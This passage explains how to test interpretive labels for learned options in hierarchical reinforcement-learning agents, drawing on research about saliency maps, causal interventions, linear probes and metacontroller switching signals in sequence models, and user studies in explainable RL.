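Readable code shows what happens after the controller picks a skill, but not why a language model picked it. Figures still need careful design, because 78 skills are too many to give each its own colour. Cupiał and colleagues sort them into five broad groups, including exploration, combat and item management. A figure could use one colour for each group and name each skill on a timeline below the path.

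## Testing whether a reading of an option is right

An analyst who labels option 3 "goes to the doorway" is also predicting what the option does in episodes the figures don't show. Rare behaviour, hidden memory and the controller's choice of starting points can all make a wrong label look right. Studying the same plot further won't reveal the mistake, so the analyst needs new runs in which the label could turn out to be false.

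### What went wrong with saliency maps

Researchers have often used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, without testing their interpretations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers for *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) and found 11 that used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, 40 of which proposed an explanation of the behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. One was the claim, mentioned earlier, that a Seaquest agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what experiment could disprove such a "misunderstanding".

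They then tested some explanations of their own, using agents without options and versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit:

- **Breakout.** The map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim the ball at tunnels. If that were the reason, the highlight should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. It grew weaker when the researchers moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right.
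- **The score in Amidar.** The map almost always highlighted the displayed score. The researchers changed that number in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random values. Some changes hurt the agent's performance much more than others, but the highlighting hardly differed.
- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed to be highlighted more strongly. Measurements over 1,000 frames found at most a weak relationship, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

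In the last case, counting corrected the impression before any experiment was run. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot explain behaviour without other evidence.

This lesson applies only partly to pictures of options. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which can produce images that the game would never show. A trajectory plot records real behaviour, so if the log is correct, option 3 did run along that corridor. The reading is more likely to go wrong when someone turns the picture into a label. "Option 3 went to the doorway" is a record, "option 3 goes to doorways" is a generalisation, and "option 3 heads for the doorway because it sees it" is a claim about causes.

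The experiments also covered only one training method and two games. In Breakout, the team measured the highlight, not where the agent aimed, so the agent might still aim at some tunnels, even though the result discredits the map as evidence that it does.

### From a label to a prediction

"Explores" is a poor label because almost any path fits it. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) offer a better format in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, where their algorithm describes what an agent can do as a set of conditions and a result. One description, from a game resembling *The Legend of Zelda*, amounts to saying that if the monster is alive and next to the player, the player can defeat it. An analyst might describe an option this way: "Started anywhere in a room, option 3 ends within two cells of the east door in at most 30 steps."

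The algorithm also chooses tests efficiently. It finds a situation in which two candidate descriptions imply different results, then checks which one the agent matches. For example, "heads for the goal marker" and "heads for the top-left corner" both fit the MODAC runs in which the goal was in that corner. A single maze with the marker elsewhere might distinguish them, but more runs in the same maze would not.

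The whole procedure is short:

1. Write the label down as conditions and a result, along with at least one rival label that fits the same pictures.
2. Find a situation in which the two imply different behaviour.
3. Decide what counts as a success, how many runs to make, what success rate to require, and what to compare it with.
4. Run the test on fresh episodes, with seeds that played no part in choosing the label.
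5. Report every result, including the failures. If the failures suggest a better label, test that one on another fresh set.

Testing a label on fresh episodes matters because an analyst who tries enough labels will eventually find one that fits the original episodes by luck.

### Forcing the option to run from many states

Veeriah and colleagues ran two MODAC options from the same state to show how they differed. To test a label for one option, an analyst has to run that option from many states.

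A label that names a destination means that the option is a subgoal option. *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (2018) defines this as an option whose distribution of end states does not depend on where it starts. In the earlier notation for where an option ends, W(f | s) must be the same for every starting cell s. The option in the six-cell grid fails this test because it always ends in C when it starts in B, but only half the time when it starts in A.

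Some labels concern only part of the state. An option that turns the agent to face north should end with the same heading from any starting point and leave the agent's position unchanged. The paper calls this an abstract subgoal option.

To test a reading of an option, the analyst picks states from fresh episodes, restores the simulator and the agent's memory to each one, forces the controller to select the option, and records where the option ends. The sample should include states where the controller would have chosen a different option. Results for those states should go in a separate row, because the option may have had little training there.

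An overall average can hide where a label stops being true. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, tested two agents that had to collect a reward in a square room. During training, agent A found rewards anywhere in the room, while agent B found them only in the south. Tested with rewards in the south, both looked competent. The researchers then moved the reward:

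| Location of the reward | Agent A collects it | Agent B collects it |
|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

"Collects the reward" is a good label for A. For B, it needs the words "in the south".

Forcing an option can also change more than the analyst intends. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for interventions that alter other relevant parts of the situation, such as teleporting the agent. An agent with memory may behave oddly after being moved to a different room because its memory no longer matches what it sees. Restoring a complete saved state avoids this problem. They also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which can remember the earlier ones, so it is best to intervene once and then restart from a saved state.

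### A worked example

In an invented example, a first-person agent is in a building where every room has four doors. Option 3 usually ends at the east door in the trajectory plots, so the analyst labels it "goes to the east door" and requires a success rate of at least 80%.

Doors are easy to reach by accident, so the test needs a baseline. Guessing one of four doors would give 25%, but this ignores the shape of the rooms and the possibility of reaching no door at all. A better baseline is to run a different option, chosen at random, from the same state for the same number of steps. The analyst takes one state from each of 200 fresh episodes and gets these counts:

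| | Other option reaches the east door | Other option does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 3 reaches the east door** | 40 | 84 | 124 |
| **Option 3 does not** | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| **Total** | 52 | 148 | 200 |

Option 3 succeeds 62% of the time and the baseline 26%. To see whether the difference could be luck, the analyst looks at the 96 states in which only one of the two runs succeeded. If option 3 were no better than the others, it would succeed in about 48 of these, with a standard deviation of √96 ÷ 2 = 4.9. It succeeded in 84, more than seven standard deviations above 48.

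Option 3 clearly has something to do with the east door, yet the label falls well short of 80%. Splitting the results by what the agent could see at the start shows why:

| At the start | States | Option 3 reaches the east door | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| East door in view | 110 | 101 (92%) | 28 (25%) |
| East door not in view | 90 | 23 (26%) | 24 (27%) |

When the agent couldn't see the east door, option 3 did no better than the baseline. In 58 of the 67 failures in that group, the agent ended at another door in view. The analyst therefore suspects that the right label is "goes to a door in view", and that the original plots featured the east door because the controller tended to start option 3 when the agent was facing east.

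The analyst derived this second label from the 200 test states, so those states cannot also confirm it. The analyst therefore collects 100 new states in which the agent faces the west door and the other three doors are out of view. Option 3 reaches the west door in 88 of them and the east door in 4, while the baseline reaches the west door in 27. The new label passes, and the caption should report both this result and the failure of the obvious first label.

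### Changing what the agent has seen

The invented option goes to a door in view, but the runs do not show what it responds to in the image, which might be the door itself or the light around it. To find out, an analyst can keep the agent's true position fixed and change its observations.

An experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows that a reading can fit an agent's usual behaviour and still be wrong. Two agents had to reach a reward at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where a sand floor meant that the reward was on the left and a grass floor meant that it was on the right. Agent B trained with every combination of floor and reward position. In mazes like those A had trained in, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, B still went left 99.6% of the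 time when the reward was there, but A did so only 53.6% of the time. A had been following the floor, yet a plot of its paths in the original mazes would have supported the label "goes to the reward" almost perfectly.

If an agent has memory, what it saw earlier also affects how its options behave. The analyst can record two episodes that pass through the same place after different cues, save the network's memory from each, and run the option from one saved simulator state with each memory in turn. If the option takes different paths, the memory must be the cause, since nothing else differs.

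The reverse experiment keeps the memory and changes the position. In another of Déletang and colleagues' mazes, a floor tile at the start told the agent which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor. One agent had a recurrent network and the other had no memory at all, yet both nearly always succeeded. The researchers suspected that the second agent walked along the wall on the correct side and used its position as a reminder. They therefore pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway through:

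| Cue | Push | Agent with memory ends on the correct side | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | No | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Grass | Yes | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand | No | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Sand | Yes | 99.6% | 0.4% |

An option that keeps the agent near the left wall might be storing a cue, or it might just be following the shortest route. Pushing the agent off its path would distinguish these explanations, which a map of undisturbed runs could not do.

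### Removing or swapping the option

An option's label often implies the role it plays in the task as well as the path it follows. If option 3 is how the agent gets from room to room, removing it should leave the agent stuck in its first room more often. To remove an option, the analyst sets the controller's probability of choosing it to zero, scales up the other probabilities so that they add to 1, and runs the agent again on the same seeds.

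Removing an option can lower performance whatever the option does, because the controller never learned to work without it, so the result needs a comparison. If removing option 3 lowers the success rate from 80% to 50%, but removing any other option lowers it to about 52%, the drop is little evidence that option 3 is for doorways. Counting where the failures happen is more informative, because if the label is right, they should happen at doors in particular.

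If removing an option doesn't lower performance, its label may still be right, because another option may do the same thing. Henaff and colleagues, for example, added duplicate options to Scalable Option Learning without affecting its performance. Removing the suspected duplicates together would show whether this is the reason.

Swapping tests whether a behaviour comes from an option itself or from the situations in which the controller picks it. The controller chooses as usual, but whenever it picks option 3, the analyst runs option 1 instead. If the agent still walks to the door, the behaviour probably comes from the situations, not from option 3.

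### Looking for options inside a sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) carried out an unusually thorough set of checks of this kind in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They asked whether a network that learns only to predict the next action develops something like options internally.

The researchers recorded expert agents visiting coloured cells in a set order. One environment was a 7 × 7 grid, and the other had a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, that moves by applying forces at its eight joints. A subgoal was to reach one colour or, in the grid, a fixed pair of colours. A sequence model, the type of network behind language models, learned to predict each agent's next action and observation from what had come before. The recordings did not include the subgoals, but the researchers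 knew them because they had designed the tasks.

As the model processes a step, each of its layers passes on a vector of 256 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the current subgoal from that vector. It computes a weighted sum of the 256 numbers for each subgoal and converts the sums into probabilities. The researchers trained the probe's weights using the true subgoals and left the model unchanged.

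In the grid, the probe was right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. Random guessing among the four subgoals would be right 25% of the time. A perfect score is impossible, because an agent's first steps towards red may be the same as its first steps towards green. The probe's confidence in the correct subgoal rose as each agent's behaviour revealed it.

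A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The researchers therefore tried to control the model.

**Controllers for known subgoals.** For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U that adjusts the vector e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

The model's own weights stayed fixed. The researchers then switched the matrices on in the right order for a new task. The grid tasks in training had three subgoals, while the new one had six in an order the model had not seen. The controlled model completed the new tasks at a high rate in both environments.

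Changing the subgoal worked best in the middle layers, although the probe could still decode it near the output. The layers where a subgoal is easiest to decode may therefore not be the ones where changing it has the most effect.

These matrices were trained using the true subgoals, and each can contain up to 65,536 adjustable numbers, so training them might have taught the model some of the behaviour. Success on longer tasks in new orders makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation.

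**The switching signal.** Next, the team trained a second network, the metacontroller, without any subgoal labels. At each step it proposes a new code z̃, a list of eight numbers that determines the matrix U. A switching signal β between 0 and 1 decides how much of the proposal to use:

new code = β × z̃ + (1 − β) × old code

The old code continues when β is near 0, and the new code replaces it when β is near 1, so β acts as an option's termination function.

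Kobayashi and colleagues plotted β over time, above a strip coloured by the true subgoal. In three example runs for each environment, β stayed near 0 and jumped towards 1 when the subgoal changed. They call the resulting division "essentially perfect". For a later analysis, they judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals. They could have checked this more precisely by measuring the share of subgoal changes with a switch within a few steps, and the share of switches with no subgoal change nearby.

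A plot of β can line up with every subgoal change even if the codes mean nothing. This would happen if β jumped whenever the ant stepped on a coloured cell. The metacontroller also sees the whole recording during training, including later steps, which makes a match easier to achieve.

To test the codes themselves, the researchers let the ant act under randomly sampled codes and saved those that were active when it reached a particular colour. They labelled these codes accordingly, for example "go to blue". They then inserted them in new layouts at step 30, when the ant might already be heading somewhere else:

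| Test | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the chosen colour in a new layout | 23% | 36% |
| Makes a transition between colours that never occurs in training | 10% | 24% |

This is stronger evidence than the plot because the researchers chose when to apply the code. If a switch in the code merely accompanied a change of subgoal, it could not make the ant turn round. The baseline is also needed because the ant reached the chosen colour 23% of the time anyway.

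However, the effect is modest. Even with the "go to blue" code, the ant failed to reach its target in 64% of runs, so "makes blue more likely" would be a more accurate label. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts and the training recordings rarely showed an agent turning back.

In a further experiment, training the model's weights together with the metacontroller failed. In most versions, the switching signal jumped once at the very beginning and never again, as it would with an option that never stops.

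The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises the amount of information in the codes, but it has no term for subgoals. With a fixed model, the versions whose switches matched the subgoals predicted actions much better for only slightly more information, so training strongly favoured them. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that learning to predict actions had already organised the model around subgoals. When the model could change at the same time, this advantage disappeared. The objective still reached a minimum, so an analyst could not have told from a low training loss that the structure was missing.

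All of these checks depended on knowing the subgoals. The researchers used them to train the probe and the first controllers, to colour the strip under the switching signal, and to decide which codes to call "go to blue". In NetHack or an unfamiliar maze, nobody has a list of subgoals. An analyst can still force options to run and compare the results with a baseline, but has to label each option from its observed behaviour, with no known subgoals to check the label against.

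### Asking other people to predict the next segment

Even an accurate label may be of little use if only its author understands it. One way to check is to give the label to people who did not write it and ask them to predict what the agent will do next.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for tests of this kind. Researchers often ask participants whether an explanation was clear or satisfying, which measures their opinion of it rather than whether it helps them. Gyevnar and Towers propose asking participants to predict the agent's next action, next subgoal or overall goal. The next subgoal is often the most useful target, because a single action explains little in an episode of thousands of steps. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true subgoal, so researchers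 may have to label subgoals by hand. Options partly solve this problem because the log records where each segment ended, and participants can predict that ending without anyone having to decide what the agent intended.

Of the 238 explainable reinforcement learning papers that Saulières counted, only 55 included a user study. Several studies come close to testing pictures or descriptions of options.

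Verma and colleagues compared descriptions of an agent's high-level capabilities with descriptions of its primitive actions, and found that people could understand and reason with the capability descriptions more easily. This supports using behaviour that lasts several steps as a unit of explanation. But the descriptions used terms that people already knew, and the agents acted in fully observable, deterministic environments, so the result may not extend to unlabelled options in a first-person maze.

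*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes an experiment in which people saw an agent's entire planned route, a subgoal extracted from it, or a random point along it. The results suggested that a subgoal was enough when people did not need the details. However, participants reported whether they felt able to predict the route, and they could have been wrong.

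In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, with or without explanations, and then predicted the next action in new episodes. The predictions served only to get participants thinking about the agent before they wrote their own explanations, so the study is not evidence about which explanation leads to better predictions.

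*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) mainly proposes a new way to display trajectories, and includes a small pilot study. A network compresses each game image into a short vector, and an algorithm groups vectors that are close together in both content and time. The display shows one typical image per group, both on a map with lines connecting the images and in a left-to-right row called the slider. The groups come from the images, not from an agent's options.

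Nine people with a computer science background but no expertise in reinforcement learning took part. They watched an animation of an agent playing an Atari game and had to find the matching run among six, using either the new display or six full animations. Each person did this for five games with both displays. Takagi and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays in accuracy, confidence or perceived difficulty, and described the two as comparably accurate.

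That conclusion is weak because only nine people took part. Even if all nine had chosen correctly with one display and only five with the other, the difference would not have been significant under Fisher's exact test, which the team used (p = 0.08). Participants also only had to match two pictures of the same run, not predict anything. Their comments are more informative for a designer. Most found the display useful, but they preferred the slider to the map, and some found the map cluttered or hard to follow. Takagi and colleagues treat many of the results as preliminary.

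The format used in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suits a study of option labels. Participants see a map, predict which way the agent will go, and then learn the correct answer. One of the two groups also receives an explanation.

An analyst could adapt this by showing both groups the state at the start of a segment and the option's number, but giving only one group the label. Suppose there are four possible endings, and the group with labels picks the right one 71% of the time. If the group without labels is right 48% of the time, perhaps because the nearest door is an obvious guess, the labels add 23 points. Comparing the group with labels to random guessing, at 25%, would put the gain at 46 points.

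The segments should be sampled at random, without excluding those in which the option did something unexpected. The analysis should compare each person's average score. If 20 people each judge 30 segments, the 600 answers still come from only 20 people, and one person who misunderstood the label could account for 30 of the errors.
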